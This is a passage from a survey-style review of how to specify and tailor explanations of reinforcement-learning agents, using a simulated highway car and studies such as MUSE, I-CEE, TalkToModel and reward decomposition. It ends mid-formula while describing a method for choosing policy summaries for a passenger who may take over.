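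Amitai and colleagues explain that such requests are complex or impossible to express in the logic behind the menus, but this may not always be the main obstacle. The simulator records the speed and position of the agent's car and of the nearest others, so a designer could define a predicate for "faster than 28 metres per second" in much the same way as one for "in lane 1". Emergency vehicles are a different problem because ASQ-IT searches a library of recorded drives, and none of those drives include them. The team would have to add emergency vehicles to the simulator and record new drives.

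Some requests conflict with the wish for a simple interface. An earlier version of ASQ-IT let users specify states in the middle of a clip, such as a zigzag from lane 1 to lane 4 and back. The final menus lacked this option, and participants in a second study asked for it. But people in the first study had said they wanted fewer options in general.

The menus also limit what the team can learn later. Someone who studied only a log of menu queries would see many about lanes and none about braking cars, because users had no way to ask about braking. A free-text box beside the menus would record those requests even if the system could not answer them yet.

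### Sort the questions by how much behaviour they cover

A team can use the XAI question bank's categories, such as "why" and "what if", to identify what kind of answer people want. For an agent, the team also has to work out how much behaviour the answer should cover. "Why did the car move left?" calls for a local explanation, while "Why does it overtake instead of staying behind slow cars?" calls for a global one.

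van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, developed a way to answer both kinds of question by comparing what the agent does with an alternative that the user suggests. The method creates a second policy that favours the user's alternative, using the sum

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

where Q_t is the agent's learned Q-value, Q_I is a bonus for the actions the user suggested, and Q_f is the resulting value for the second policy. In the earlier example of a slow car close ahead, "move left" had a Q-value of 3.9 and "go slower" had 3.2. Suppose a passenger asks why the car doesn't slow down. A bonus of 0.8 raises "go slower" to 4.0, so the second policy brakes. The bonus fades as the simulation moves away from the starting state, and the car gradually returns to its usual driving. The method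 simulates both policies, translates the results into terms that people understand, and reports the consequences that differ. The passenger might learn that the car gets past within ten seconds under one policy and stays stuck behind the slow car under the other.

Van der Waa and colleagues surveyed 82 participants on what sort of explanation they preferred for the behaviour of an agent that crosses a small grid while avoiding traps, a monster and a forest. Participants compared sample explanations in pairs and picked the one that better helped them understand the agent's behaviour. Some samples addressed only the next action and others the whole policy. Some listed every consequence, while others gave only the differences from the second-best option. The researchers then asked participants which properties had influenced their choices. Participants favoured explanations that addressed the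 agent's strategy and those with ample information.

This is weak evidence that people generally need policy-level explanations. The researchers point out that the best next move was usually obvious in the simple grid, so an explanation of a single action may have seemed trivial. Such an explanation might not seem trivial on a crowded highway. The survey also measured which explanations people found helpful, not how well they understood the agent afterwards.

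The StarCraft study recorded the questions that pairs thought of during a match, while the survey asked people to choose among finished explanations. The pairs mostly asked about particular events, which seems to contradict the survey, but someone following a busy scene may never ask about strategy and still find an explanation of it useful. A highway team can allow for this by recording people's questions before showing them sample explanations, so that the samples do not influence the questions.

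### Separate needs for explanation from faults in the agent

Some complaints about an agent concern faults that an explanation would not fix. Clinicians in the sepsis study made several such complaints while thinking aloud or in short interviews afterwards, although the study was not designed to elicit needs. For example, the AI's middle level of fluids was 75 millilitres over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". The level was so low because the designers had divided past doses into groups of roughly equal size, and most four-hour periods involved little fluid.

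The four-hour interval caused a similar problem. Clinicians accepted it for stable patients, but they didn't want to commit to a risky treatment for that long without checking whether it was working. These complaints should go to the people who build the agent, as requirements for its actions and timing.

Other comments did concern information. Eleven clinicians said they would examine the patient before deciding, for example by using ultrasound or raising the patient's legs to see whether fluids were likely to help. The AI had no access to such results. An explanation cannot supply them, but it can list the facts the agent does not use, so that clinicians can give the agent's advice less weight when those facts matter. Eight clinicians expected the AI to follow the standard guidelines, under which doctors give fluids first and add vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. A useful global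 explanation for them would show when the policy departs from the guidelines and the expected benefit of doing so.

Several clinicians wanted evidence that the system improved outcomes before they would use it, but they disagreed about what would count. Some suggested a randomized trial, while one said he or she could be convinced by a demonstration that the AI made the same choices 95% of the time. Like the pathologists in the earlier study, these clinicians wanted facts about the system as a whole at the outset, but a policy summary would not satisfy them, because it would show what the agent does without showing that patients benefit.

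The study does not show how clinicians would respond to an explanation designed for reinforcement learning. Sivaraman and colleagues used a standard technique for explaining classifiers, because methods specific to reinforcement learning would have required a different way of training the agent or an accurate model of how patients' conditions develop.

### Write a requirement that someone can check

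A developer with a well-sorted list of questions still needs a way to judge when the work is done. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) provides a one-page form for assessing how well a system explains itself or for specifying what it should explain. For global explanations, the form covers whether users have information on how the system works and how well it works. Under a more detailed checklist, users should get a description of the system's structure and the process it follows, along with its performance, risks and limitations, including situations in which nobody should use it. If the system learned from data, the checklist also covers the data's source, size and preparation.

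The form's section on local explanations lists the types of question the system can answer, such as "why", "why not" and "what if". It also covers whether explanations are interactive, whether they can be customised for individuals, and whether the system produces them automatically.

Before filling in the form, a team has to identify the people involved, their goals, and the risks they consider acceptable. These factors determine how much information is enough. Winikoff and colleagues give the example of a domestic robot, whose elderly owner needs to know less about its workings and limitations than the agency that certifies it.

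Suppose the highway car's assessor asks, "When is this car dangerous?" This question belongs under limitations on the checklist, where the team has to confirm that there is an adequate description. People could disagree about what "adequate" means, so the team has to specify it as a requirement that anyone can check, such as "For each hazard on the agreed list, the explanation must state how many of 1,000 simulated drives included it and how many of those ended in a collision, and must show a clip of each outcome that occurred."

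The form includes a question about how reliably explanations reflect the system's real reasons, but treats it as not applicable if a system gives no local explanations. Global explanations can be wrong too. A surrogate can have high overall fidelity to the policy and still be wrong just before a crash. A team using a decision tree as a surrogate should therefore add its own requirement, such as "The tree must choose the same action as the policy in at least 95% of states in the five seconds before a collision." The clips in a policy summary show what the agent really did, but the selection can mislead, so a team using one might require a statement of how the clips were chosen.

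Winikoff and colleagues tried the form on six systems. One was a reinforcement-learning system for groups of robots that perform tasks such as search and rescue. It provides a policy summary and answers three kinds of question: when the robots take an action, why they don't take it in a given state, and what they do under given conditions. Only the "why not" question clearly matched a type on the form, and the researchers had to interpret the others as variants of "how to be that" and "what if". So far, only its creators have used the form, and they have left for future work the question of using it to specify requirements. The assessor's requirement above therefore extends their method in a way they did not test.

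### Three highway users and their requirements

The table below illustrates the procedure with invented questions for the assessor, the developer and the passenger. A real team would have to get the numbers from the people concerned.

| Person | Decision | Question | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety assessor | Whether to approve the car, and for what traffic | In which situations does it crash, and how often do they arise? | For each hazard on the agreed list, in light and in heavy traffic, state how many of 1,000 drives included it and how many of those ended in a collision. Show a clip of each outcome that occurred. |
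| Developer | Whether to release version B or keep version A | Where do the versions drive differently, and does B change lanes for no good reason? | Show ten states in which the versions choose different actions, with ten seconds of driving by each version from the same state. Give each version's lane changes per minute on an open road. |
| Passenger | When to take the wheel | What does the road look like just before the car gets into trouble? | Start every clip of a failure at least five seconds before it. After watching, passengers must recognise at least eight of ten new dangerous situations in time to take over. |

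The assessor's hazard list needs sources besides the agent's Q-values, which may not reveal a hazard such as hard-braking drivers. The team would have to identify such a hazard from accident records or expert advice and, if it is rare in ordinary simulated drives, stage it in the simulator. The team would then have to report staged drives separately, because they do not show how often the hazard arises in normal traffic.

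The passenger's requirement includes a test of the person as well as a rule about clips, because a passenger can't pause the drive to look something up. The five-second rule responds to a problem Amitai and colleagues observed. People using HIGHLIGHTS to look for faults in the highway car complained that clips often showed a state close to a crash without the events leading up to it.

One person may need more than one row. Winikoff and colleagues cite interviews by Hoffman and colleagues in which people took on the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles other than their own. A developer who rides in the test car must make a passenger's decision as well as a developer's. The team should therefore attach each requirement to a decision instead of a job title.

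The team can then take the draft back to the people it questioned and show them made-up results. For example, it might tell the assessor that the car crashed in 2 of 40 encounters with a hard-braking driver, then change the figure to 20. If the assessor would make the same decision in both cases, either the requirement specifies the wrong information or the assessor also needs something else, such as the car's speed when it crashed.

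## Carrying tailored explanations over from supervised models to policies

Researchers have built methods that tailor explanations of classifiers to the features a user cares about, what the user already knows, or the question the user asks. A team that knows what each person needs explained about a policy could borrow these methods, but each relies on something that is true of classifiers and not of policies.

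*Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as a series of related decisions in pursuit of a goal or total reward, where each decision can depend on earlier decisions, current observations and expected future states. A classifier's prediction is the special case of a single decision. Techniques for explaining classifiers can therefore run on a policy and still leave out most of what matters. For example, a technique that finds influential features could show that the highway car moved left because of the gap ahead, but not what the car stood to gain over the next ten seconds or what it would do if the left lane filled up.

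### MUSE: rules for the features a user names

MUSE, which Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, explains a classifier with if-then rules on two levels. The outer rules divide the cases into regions, and the inner rules describe how the classifier labels the cases in each region. Suppose a doctor wants to know how a model that predicts depression treats patients with different habits. She names exercise and smoking, and MUSE might return these made-up rules:

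- If the patient smokes and does not exercise:
  - if she sleeps badly, predict depression;
  - if she sleeps well and has no other illness, predict healthy.
- If the patient exercises and does not smoke:
  - if she has had depression before, predict depression;
  - if she has not, predict healthy.

Letting the user name features takes only a small change to the algorithm. MUSE starts with a pool of candidate conditions, such as "aged 50 or over and female", and by default can use any of them in the outer rules. If the user names features, MUSE builds the outer rules only from conditions on those features.

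To choose among the possible sets of rules, MUSE looks for the set R with the highest score:

λ₁f₁(R) + λ₂f₂(R) + λ₃f₃(R) + λ₄f₄(R) + λ₅f₅(R)

The term f₁ rises as the rules use fewer conditions in total, f₂ as the outer and inner rules share fewer features, and f₃ as fewer cases fall under more than one rule. The term f₄ counts the cases that at least one rule covers, and f₅ rises as the rules disagree with the classifier less often. The weights λ₁ to λ₅ set how much each term matters. There are also hard limits, which in the experiments were 20 rules, five regions, and seven conditions in any outer or inner rule.

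Finding the best set of rules would take too long, so MUSE uses a search that starts with the best single rule and keeps making changes that improve the score. Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that the result scores at least about a fifth as high as the best possible set. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because four of the five terms start from a large constant and subtract a penalty, so even an empty set of rules scores well unless the weight on coverage is very high. The measured fidelity is better evidence. On about 33,000 health records, the rules matched a neural network's predictions about 80% of the time with an average of ten conditions per rule, while rival methods needed at least 20 to do as well.

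In the user study, 33 people each saw rules from MUSE or from one of two older methods. They answered five questions, such as whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to be labelled healthy. People who used MUSE without naming any features got 94.5% right and took 160 seconds per question, compared with 89.2% and 231 seconds for one older method and 83.7% and 369 seconds for the other. Another 11 people answered the same questions with rules customised to each question, so that a question about a smoker who did not exercise came with smoking and exercise in the outer rules. They got 98.3% right and took 78 seconds per question.

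People evidently find answers faster when the rules are organised around the features in the question. But the experimenters chose those features, so the study does not show that doctors would name useful ones. The experimenters also marked the answers against the rules rather than the neural network, so a participant could read every rule correctly and still be wrong about the network wherever the two disagreed. *Incremental XAI* (2024) points out that the rules may use different features in each region, leaving users to relate one region to another themselves.

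### Rules for a car that chooses its own situations

An assessor could apply MUSE to the highway car by treating each state as a case and each action as a label. She might name traffic density and receive rules such as "in heavy traffic, if a car is within 20 metres ahead and the left lane is free, move left". The algorithm would run unchanged, but the data would be a problem. A model that classifies patients doesn't affect which patients exist, whereas the car's policy helps determine which highway states occur. If the car always keeps a gap of at least 20 metres, the recorded drives contain no smaller gaps, so the rules cannot describe what the car would do if the gap were smaller. If the developers retrain the car, it may get into different situations, so they have to record new drives before they can trust the rules again.

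Rare hazards are especially likely to be missing from the rules. In the experiments, MUSE considered only conditions that held for at least 1% of the data. A thousand default drives of 40 seconds produce 40,000 states, so a condition would have to hold in at least 400 of them. If a driver ahead braked hard for three seconds in each of ten drives, that would make only 30 states, and "the car ahead is braking hard" could not appear in any rule, whichever features the assessor named. The team could lower the threshold, which would make the pool of conditions much larger, or stage more encounters with braking drivers.

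Reinforcement learning has partial counterparts to MUSE. Saulières counts only two works that build a surrogate from rules, and another 12 that train the policy as a set of rules from the start. Baier and colleagues cite methods that summarize a policy by grouping similar states, and these groups resemble MUSE's regions. There seems to be no method that lets a user name features and then chooses the regions and rules of a policy together.

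### How 99% agreement becomes 37%

Suppose someone does build such a surrogate, and it chooses the same action as the policy on 99% of steps. Suppose also that its errors are independent, meaning that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that the surrogate matches the policy throughout an episode of 100 steps is then

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. For the highway car's default drive of 40 steps, it is 67%. To match 95% of 100-step episodes, the surrogate would have to agree with the policy on about 99.95% of steps.

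Fidelity that is acceptable for explaining a classifier can therefore be far too low for explaining a policy. *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (2020), by another group, found that MUSE's fidelity ranged from about 0.72 to 0.88. A surrogate that is wrong about one patient in eight may still be useful, because an error about one patient does not affect the next. But if a surrogate agrees with a policy on 88% of steps and its errors are independent, it would match the policy at every step in only about three of every million 100-step episodes.

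Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure could be much higher or lower than 37%. If the surrogate makes exactly one error in every 100-step episode, it agrees with the policy on 99% of steps but never matches a whole episode. If it makes ten errors in one of every ten episodes and none in the others, it still agrees on 99% of steps but matches 90% of episodes. Those ten errors might all occur behind hard-braking drivers.

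The calculation also leaves out what happens after the first error. If a team uses the surrogate to predict where the car will end up, one wrong action leads to a state that the real car would not have reached, and for which the surrogate may have had no training data. If errors are independent, a 100-step episode contains one wrong step on average. If the surrogate is instead wrong at every step after its first error, more than a third of steps are wrong on average, even though it was 99% accurate while it followed the policy's path.

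Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, guard against this when they train a decision tree to imitate a policy. They use the DAgger algorithm, which trains the tree on states that the policy reaches and states that the tree reaches when it acts by itself. The tree can then learn what the policy would do after one of the tree's own mistakes. A surrogate for a classifier does not need this step, because its errors do not change which cases come next.

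Exact agreement can also be too strict a standard. A surrogate that changes lanes one second later than the policy fails to match the episode, though both cars may end up in the same place. Some disagreements matter more than others. In the earlier table of Q-values, choosing "move right" over "go faster" on the open road loses 0.1, while choosing "go faster" over "move left" behind the slow car loses 4.8. A team could report the Q-value lost at each disagreement alongside fidelity. Since the Q-values may not reflect a hazard, the team could also compare how often the policy and the surrogate crash when each drives.

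### I-CEE: examples for what a person does not yet see

MUSE depends on users knowing which features to name. *I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates a user's expertise and selects examples to fill the gaps. It explains image classifiers, and "expertise" here means the ability to tell classes apart using particular visual concepts, such as the look of a bird's head.

The system first finds a set of concepts in the classifier's internal features. The user then labels some images, and the system gives each concept a weight between 0 and 1, chosen so that the classifier gives the same labels as the user when each concept is scaled by its weight. If all the weights are close to 1, the user reasons much as the classifier does. A weight near 0 means that the user ignores that concept.

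I-CEE uses this simulated user to score every training image. It measures how much the simulated user's confidence in the classifier's label falls when it adds a heat map of the pixels that influenced the classifier, and picks the images with the largest falls. A large fall suggests that the user doesn't associate the highlighted area with that label. The idea comes from research on the hypercorrection effect, in which people learn more from a correction when they were confident in their error.

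Rong and colleagues first tested I-CEE on simulated users. One could tell coloured shapes apart only by colour and another only by shape. The colour user learned to predict the classifier's decisions well from examples chosen for that user, but poorly from examples chosen for the shape user. But on one of three sets of real images, I-CEE did worse than two simpler ways of choosing examples, possibly because the images were too blurry for useful heat maps.

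The researchers then recruited 100 people. Half saw 20 examples chosen by I-CEE, and half saw 20 chosen by Bayesian Teaching, an earlier method that treats all users alike. Participants then predicted the classifier's labels for 15 new images. I-CEE improved their accuracy by 11.5% on traffic signs but made no significant difference overall on birds. On the birds that the classifier got wrong, people who saw I-CEE's examples correctly predicted its label 46.3% of the time, compared with 40.3% for the others.

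But I-CEE did not estimate the expertise of these 100 people. The experimenters had everyone study two of the four classes, so that they would think like one simulated user defined in advance, and gave them examples chosen for that user. The study therefore supports choosing examples to address a known gap in someone's knowledge, but it doesn't test whether I-CEE can find that gap in a real person. Rong and colleagues leave open how to do that from a small number of labels.

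### Choosing driving clips for one passenger

A similar system for the highway car could show a passenger various states, ask what the car will do next, and work out which concepts the passenger overlooks. A passenger who predicts well except when another car approaches quickly from behind would then see clips of that situation. A single image can't show how fast a car is approaching, so the questions would need short clips too.

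Someone can also predict an agent's next action correctly while misunderstanding its strategy. Zhang and colleagues give an example from a simulated rescue mission, in which a robot engineer clears rubble so that a medic can reach victims. The engineer may either explore every room before clearing anything or clear rubble as soon as it finds it. In one state, it goes east under both strategies, which differ only in what it does next. Someone who correctly predicts "east" may therefore have the wrong strategy in mind, and only a longer trajectory would reveal the mistake.

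The natural unit for testing and teaching is therefore a trajectory, which makes personalisation more laborious. Predicting ten seconds of driving takes longer than labelling a picture, and a prediction can be partly right in many ways. I-CEE also selects from a fixed set of training images, whereas a team explaining a policy has to generate the trajectories, then decide where each clip starts and ends.

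Reinforcement learning again has a partial counterpart to I-CEE. Rong and colleagues cite several methods that use a model of the user to explain policies, but they criticise earlier work for assuming the same user model for everyone. Policy summaries fitted to a person's beliefs about the agent are closer to I-CEE.

Baier and colleagues find more methods that take the user's knowledge into account for sequential decisions than for single ones, so research on policies does not simply lag behind research on classifiers. Many of these methods come from planning, in which a program works out a sequence of actions in advance from a model of the task. One technique, model reconciliation, identifies where the user misunderstands the task or the robot and corrects the misunderstanding. Baier and colleagues consider it relevant to reinforcement learning but say very little work has adapted it. A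 team that wants to personalise explanations of the highway car may therefore find more to borrow from planning than from image classification.

### TalkToModel: answers in dialogue

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets users ask questions in their own words about a classifier trained on tabular data. A language model translates each question into a short program built from a fixed list of operations. For example, a user might ask how diabetes predictions for patients over 30 would change if their body mass index rose by 10. The program selects those patients, raises the index and runs the classifier again. In one published conversation, the share of patients predicted to have diabetes rose from 53.2% to 69.9%.

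The system inserts the results into pre-written sentences, which prevents the language model from adding made-up facts to the answer. It also keeps track of earlier questions, so the user can ask "what about men?" without starting again. If the user asks which features matter, the system tries several explanation techniques and picks the most faithful one. It measures faithfulness by adding random noise to the features each technique ranks highest and checking how much the prediction changes.

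Slack and colleagues checked the operations against the XAI question bank, leaving out questions about people's social and organisational setting. The operations could express 30 of the 31 typical questions. Translating the user's words into a program was harder. The best language model produced exactly the right program for 64% to 77% of test questions, depending on the dataset, but for at most 51% of questions that combined operations in ways missing from its training data. The models were small by current standards, so translation would probably be more accurate today.

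In the user study, 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning answered ten questions about a diabetes classifier, five with TalkToModel and five with a point-and-click dashboard. On the questions they completed, healthcare workers got 91.8% right with TalkToModel and 66.1% with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. The 13 specialists made no errors with TalkToModel, but only about half said they would be more likely to use it in future. One said they would almost always rather look at the data directly.

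The experimenters supplied the questions, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. The study is therefore good evidence that people can retrieve facts more easily through dialogue, but weaker evidence that they would know which facts to ask for or make better decisions about patients afterwards.

### Asking a policy about goals and trade-offs

Some of TalkToModel's operations would work on a policy with little change. A passenger could ask what the car would do if the vehicle ahead were ten metres closer, and the system could alter the state and rerun the policy. But some altered states would be impossible, such as one with two cars in the same place, and the answer would cover only the next action. To answer a question about delayed effects, such as "What if it had stayed behind the slow car?", the system has to simulate both alternatives, as the method of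 van der Waa and colleagues does.

The operation that finds a classifier's mistakes has no direct equivalent for a policy. It relies on a dataset labelled with the right answer for every patient, and nobody has labelled the right action for every highway state. A lane change may also look wrong for several seconds before its benefit appears. Questions about mistakes therefore have to become questions about outcomes, such as how often a lane change led to hard braking within ten seconds.

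Users also ask what the agent is trying to achieve and what it gives up in return. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, answer some of these questions with a system that resembles TalkToModel. One language model interprets the question and picks an explanation tool, and others write, check and repair any code the tool needs. One tool splits a Q-value into its reward components and shows when the agent expects each to arrive. Here is how that might look for the highway car behind the slow vehicle, with invented components that add up to the earlier Q-values:

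| Action | Speed | Right lane | Collision risk | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move left | 3.8 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 3.9 |
| Go slower | 2.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 3.2 |

The car predicts that moving left will increase its speed reward by 1.2, reduce its lane reward by 0.4, and slightly raise the risk of a collision. This explanation gives a passenger who would rather travel slowly and safely a reason to object to the move, which a list of influential features would not have done.

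TalkToAgent can also compare the agent's behaviour with an alternative that the user describes loosely, such as "more conservative". Kim and colleagues tested it on a system of four connected water tanks, in which the agent sets the voltage of two pumps. For a conservative alternative, the system makes each voltage move only part of the way towards the agent's choice:

new voltage = previous new voltage + α × (agent's voltage − previous new voltage)

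With α = 0.5, a previous voltage of 4 and an agent's choice of 6, the new voltage is 5. This works because voltages can take intermediate values, whereas none of the car's five actions moves it half a lane to the left. "Conservative" also means something different in each setting. An operator may want pump voltages to change gradually, but a car that brakes gradually behind a stopped vehicle is dangerous. Users of a driving agent would need a different translation of the word, which a team would have to find out from them.

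Kim and colleagues report that TalkToAgent matched 96.7% of questions to the right tool, but this figure doesn't measure what users understood from the answers. A language model writes the answers as free text, whereas TalkToModel uses pre-written sentences, so TalkToAgent's answers could contain invented facts. Zhang and colleagues, who also used language models to explain agents, found that people without specialist knowledge struggled to spot invented facts. They reduced the number of invented facts by having the language model work from the surrogate tree's rules for the current state.

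Even then, long-term goals were difficult to identify. An expert checked explanations of the robots that explored first and found that the explanations identified the robot's specific goal in 14 of 20 cases with a short-term goal, but only 5 of 20 with a long-term goal. These are small samples from one simulated task, but they fit the concern that rules for the current state contain too little information about where the agent is heading.

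TalkToModel therefore has a counterpart for single decisions, but only a partial one for whole policies. Kim and colleagues restrict TalkToAgent to local explanations and leave policy-level ones to future work. They also mention an earlier system by Hayes and Shah that uses templates to answer questions about a robot's behaviour. ASQ-IT answers queries about a policy with clips. A dialogue system that combines these abilities seems to be missing. It would let a developer ask how the car overtakes, request examples, and then ask which part of the reward makes it weave.

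The same need could arise for agents built on language models, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as reinforcement-learning policies. A limited search of 2025 and 2026 work on explaining agents through dialogue found no method for tailoring global explanations of language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning. A search aimed at that question might find one.

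## Choosing a global explanation for a task and a kind of user

Until someone builds a dialogue system that can answer any question about a policy, a team has to choose a form of explanation in advance. Researchers have tested several forms on tasks such as predicting what an agent will do next or judging whether an update improved it. The best form depended on the task, and people did not always prefer the form that helped them most.

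### Learning what an agent prioritises

A developer who thinks the highway car changes lanes too often will want to know what it gains from changing lanes. The developer can't work this out from the reward weights alone, because an agent's priorities also depend on what is available in its environment. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained a Pac-Man agent that earned 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for eating a ghost. The agent concentrated on normal pills because the maze contained so many of them.

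Reward decomposition, the method behind the earlier table of speed, lane and collision components, reveals priorities because the agent learns to estimate each component separately. For a car that earns rewards for speed, lane changes and driving in the rightmost lane, the Q-value of an action is

Q(s, a) = Q_speed(s, a) + Q_changes(s, a) + Q_right(s, a)

A bar chart of the components shows the estimated gain from each action. The car uses these numbers to choose its actions, whereas a heat map that a separate program computes after training may not reflect how the agent chooses. The numbers are still estimates, so the chart for a badly trained car may show a gain in speed that never comes. A team that has trained its car with a single Q-value would also have to retrain it to use this version of the method. Septon and colleagues found that highway agents earned similar rewards whether they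 were trained with a single Q-value or with components, so the change need not make the car drive worse.

Each chart covers one decision. To explain the whole policy, the researchers used HIGHLIGHTS to choose eight situations and drew a chart for each. They tried this on four highway agents with different rewards:

| Agent | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Rightmost lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
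| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The 127 participants were split into four groups. Two groups saw situations selected by HIGHLIGHTS, and the other two saw situations picked at random. Within each pair, one group watched short videos and the other saw still images with bar charts. Participants then compared the agent's goals two at a time and said which one the agent prioritised, or that it was indifferent between them.

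People who saw the charts did significantly better than people who saw only videos, regardless of how the researchers had chosen the situations. The same was true in a second study, in which 159 people judged three Pac-Man agents. HIGHLIGHTS made less difference. It helped people who saw only videos in the Pac-Man study but not in the highway study, and it was not significantly better than random selection for people who saw charts in either study.

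Combining charts with HIGHLIGHTS may help when an agent's priorities are close. The Fast and Furious agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw charts of the HIGHLIGHTS situations judged it correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for charts of random situations, 26% for HIGHLIGHTS videos and 18% for random videos. But the margins of error for the top two groups overlap, and someone guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time. On a Pac-Man agent with a slight preference for ghosts, the best group was right 31% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

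Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have suited the charts too well, since it asked about the same goals the charts displayed. The study is good evidence that charts show people what an agent values, but weaker evidence that a developer would use them to find a fault. For the weaving car, the team could draw charts for lane changes on an open road, since HIGHLIGHTS usually leaves those lane changes out. If a chart shows that moving left adds 0.02 to the speed component and nothing to the other components, the developer has found the tiny gain that causes the weaving.

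### Predicting what the agent will do

Someone who works alongside an agent has to anticipate its actions, and a decision tree can show what the agent does in every state. A contrastive tree shows only where the agent departs from a policy the reader already knows. People often explain things this way. For example, "It drives like you, but never uses the fast lane" is much shorter than a full account of how the car drives.

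*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared the two kinds of tree in a maze of 20 by 20 squares. Participants first memorised the policy of a player called Alice, who moves up if her vertical position is below 10, otherwise moves down, and stays put if something blocks her way. They then saw a tree describing another player's policy and predicted that player's move from a marked square. The tree was either complete, with every branch ending in an action, or contrastive, with some branches ending in "same as Alice".

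Small trees had four or five endings, and large ones had nine or ten. The researchers analysed answers from 51 people, each of whom used both kinds of tree in all four combinations of sizes.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Right with complete | Right with contrastive | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | Complete felt easier |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete was faster and felt easier |
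| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete was faster |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | None |

Complete trees therefore did better than contrastive trees when they were the same size or smaller, and no worse when they were larger. The advantage was in speed or perceived difficulty, as no difference in accuracy was significant. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's policy in mind may have taken more effort than the contrastive trees saved.

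This may not hold for a real driving policy. The largest tree had ten endings, and the researchers expect contrastive trees to have the advantage when complete trees are much larger and harder to follow. They also excluded 36 of their 87 recruits for failing practice questions, so the results apply to people who can learn to read a tree quickly. Participants had known Alice's policy for only a few minutes. A developer who has worked on version A of the car for a year might find "same as version A" easier to use.

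When a policy is too complicated for a small tree, another option is to let readers set the level of detail. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, describe CAPS, a system that draws the policy as the kind of graph described earlier, with the agent's actions marked on the arrows. Users first supply predicates that matter to them, such as "there is a stop sign". CAPS then records up to 500 steps of the agent's behaviour, groups similar states and labels the groups with these predicates. Readers can merge groups if the graph is too crowded or split them to see more detail.

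In a user study, people with CAPS graphs correctly identified the agent's state and next action 80% of the time, compared with 10% for the next best method. Part of this large gap is probably due to how the graphs' nodes are labeled. Liu and colleagues point out that one of the two rival methods produces graphs whose nodes have no plain-language labels, which would make it hard to tell what state the agent was in.

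CAPS comes close to being the missing counterpart to MUSE, which organises a classifier's rules around features the user names. But CAPS groups the states before it uses the predicates, so an assessor who supplies the predicate "the car ahead is braking hard" will not necessarily get a group of states in which that is true. Rare hazards are also likely to be missing, because 500 steps cover only about 12 default highway drives.

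### Choosing between two versions

A developer comparing two versions of the car could watch a HIGHLIGHTS summary of each, but the summaries would probably show different situations. If one version braked more, the developer would struggle to tell whether it was more cautious or its clips contained more traffic. Amitai and Amir addressed this problem in 2022 with disagreement summaries, which start both agents from a state where they would act differently and show what each does next. According to Narayanan and colleagues, user studies showed that people picked the better agent more effectively with these summaries than with two separate ones.

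Users may also have to decide whether to accept an update to an agent. People tend to assume that a new version is an improvement, especially if they helped to train it. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested ways of countering this assumption in *Assessing Policy Updates*. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a small grid while avoiding lava, and corrected moves they disagreed with. The system then switched to whichever of several trained policies matched the most corrections. The new policy was not always better than the old one.

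The 280 participants went through five such updates. Three groups saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One saw them on the board where participants had made their corrections, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A fourth group saw no comparison, and the system adopted every update.

The most useful board to show people depended on what they had to judge. Those who saw the original board were best at judging whether the agent had improved on that board, while those who saw the board with the largest difference were best at judging whether it had improved on average across 18 boards. The second group's advantage was greatest for harmful updates, where they chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the original board.

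Satisfaction ratings did not reflect this advantage. Overall ratings were similar for all three kinds of comparison, and people who saw the original board agreed most strongly that the explanation showed how their feedback had changed the agent, although they had seen the effect on only that board.

Choosing a situation by the difference in scores has two drawbacks for a highway team. The team must agree on how to score a drive, whereas the researchers in the grid study gave everyone a scoring method. This approach can also exaggerate the importance of an exception. Suppose version B scores 1 point more than version A in 17 of 18 test situations, but crashes in the other and scores 10 points less. B's average is higher by (17 − 10) / 18 ≈ 0.4 points, but someone who sees only the situation with the largest difference will reject B. A safety assessor may be right to do so, but a developer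 deciding what to fix next also needs to see the average and several smaller differences.

### Deciding when to take over

Before a drive, passengers need an explanation that prepares them to take over from the car. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, design policy summaries for this situation. In their model, a person can interrupt the agent at any step and take control for a fixed number of steps, which incurs a fixed penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1, and the passenger would earn a total reward of 3.2 by driving for the next few seconds, or 2.2 after the penalty. Taking over is worthwhile if the car would earn 2.0 by itself, but not if it would earn 2.5. The difficulty for the passenger is knowing how well the car would do.

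Menkes and colleagues look for the set of recorded drives from which someone could best learn to predict the car. They test each candidate set on a simple classifier in place of a person. The classifier learns to predict actions from the drives in the set, and then faces states from other drives. The score for the set S is the average

score(S) = (1/n) Σ log P(a | s)

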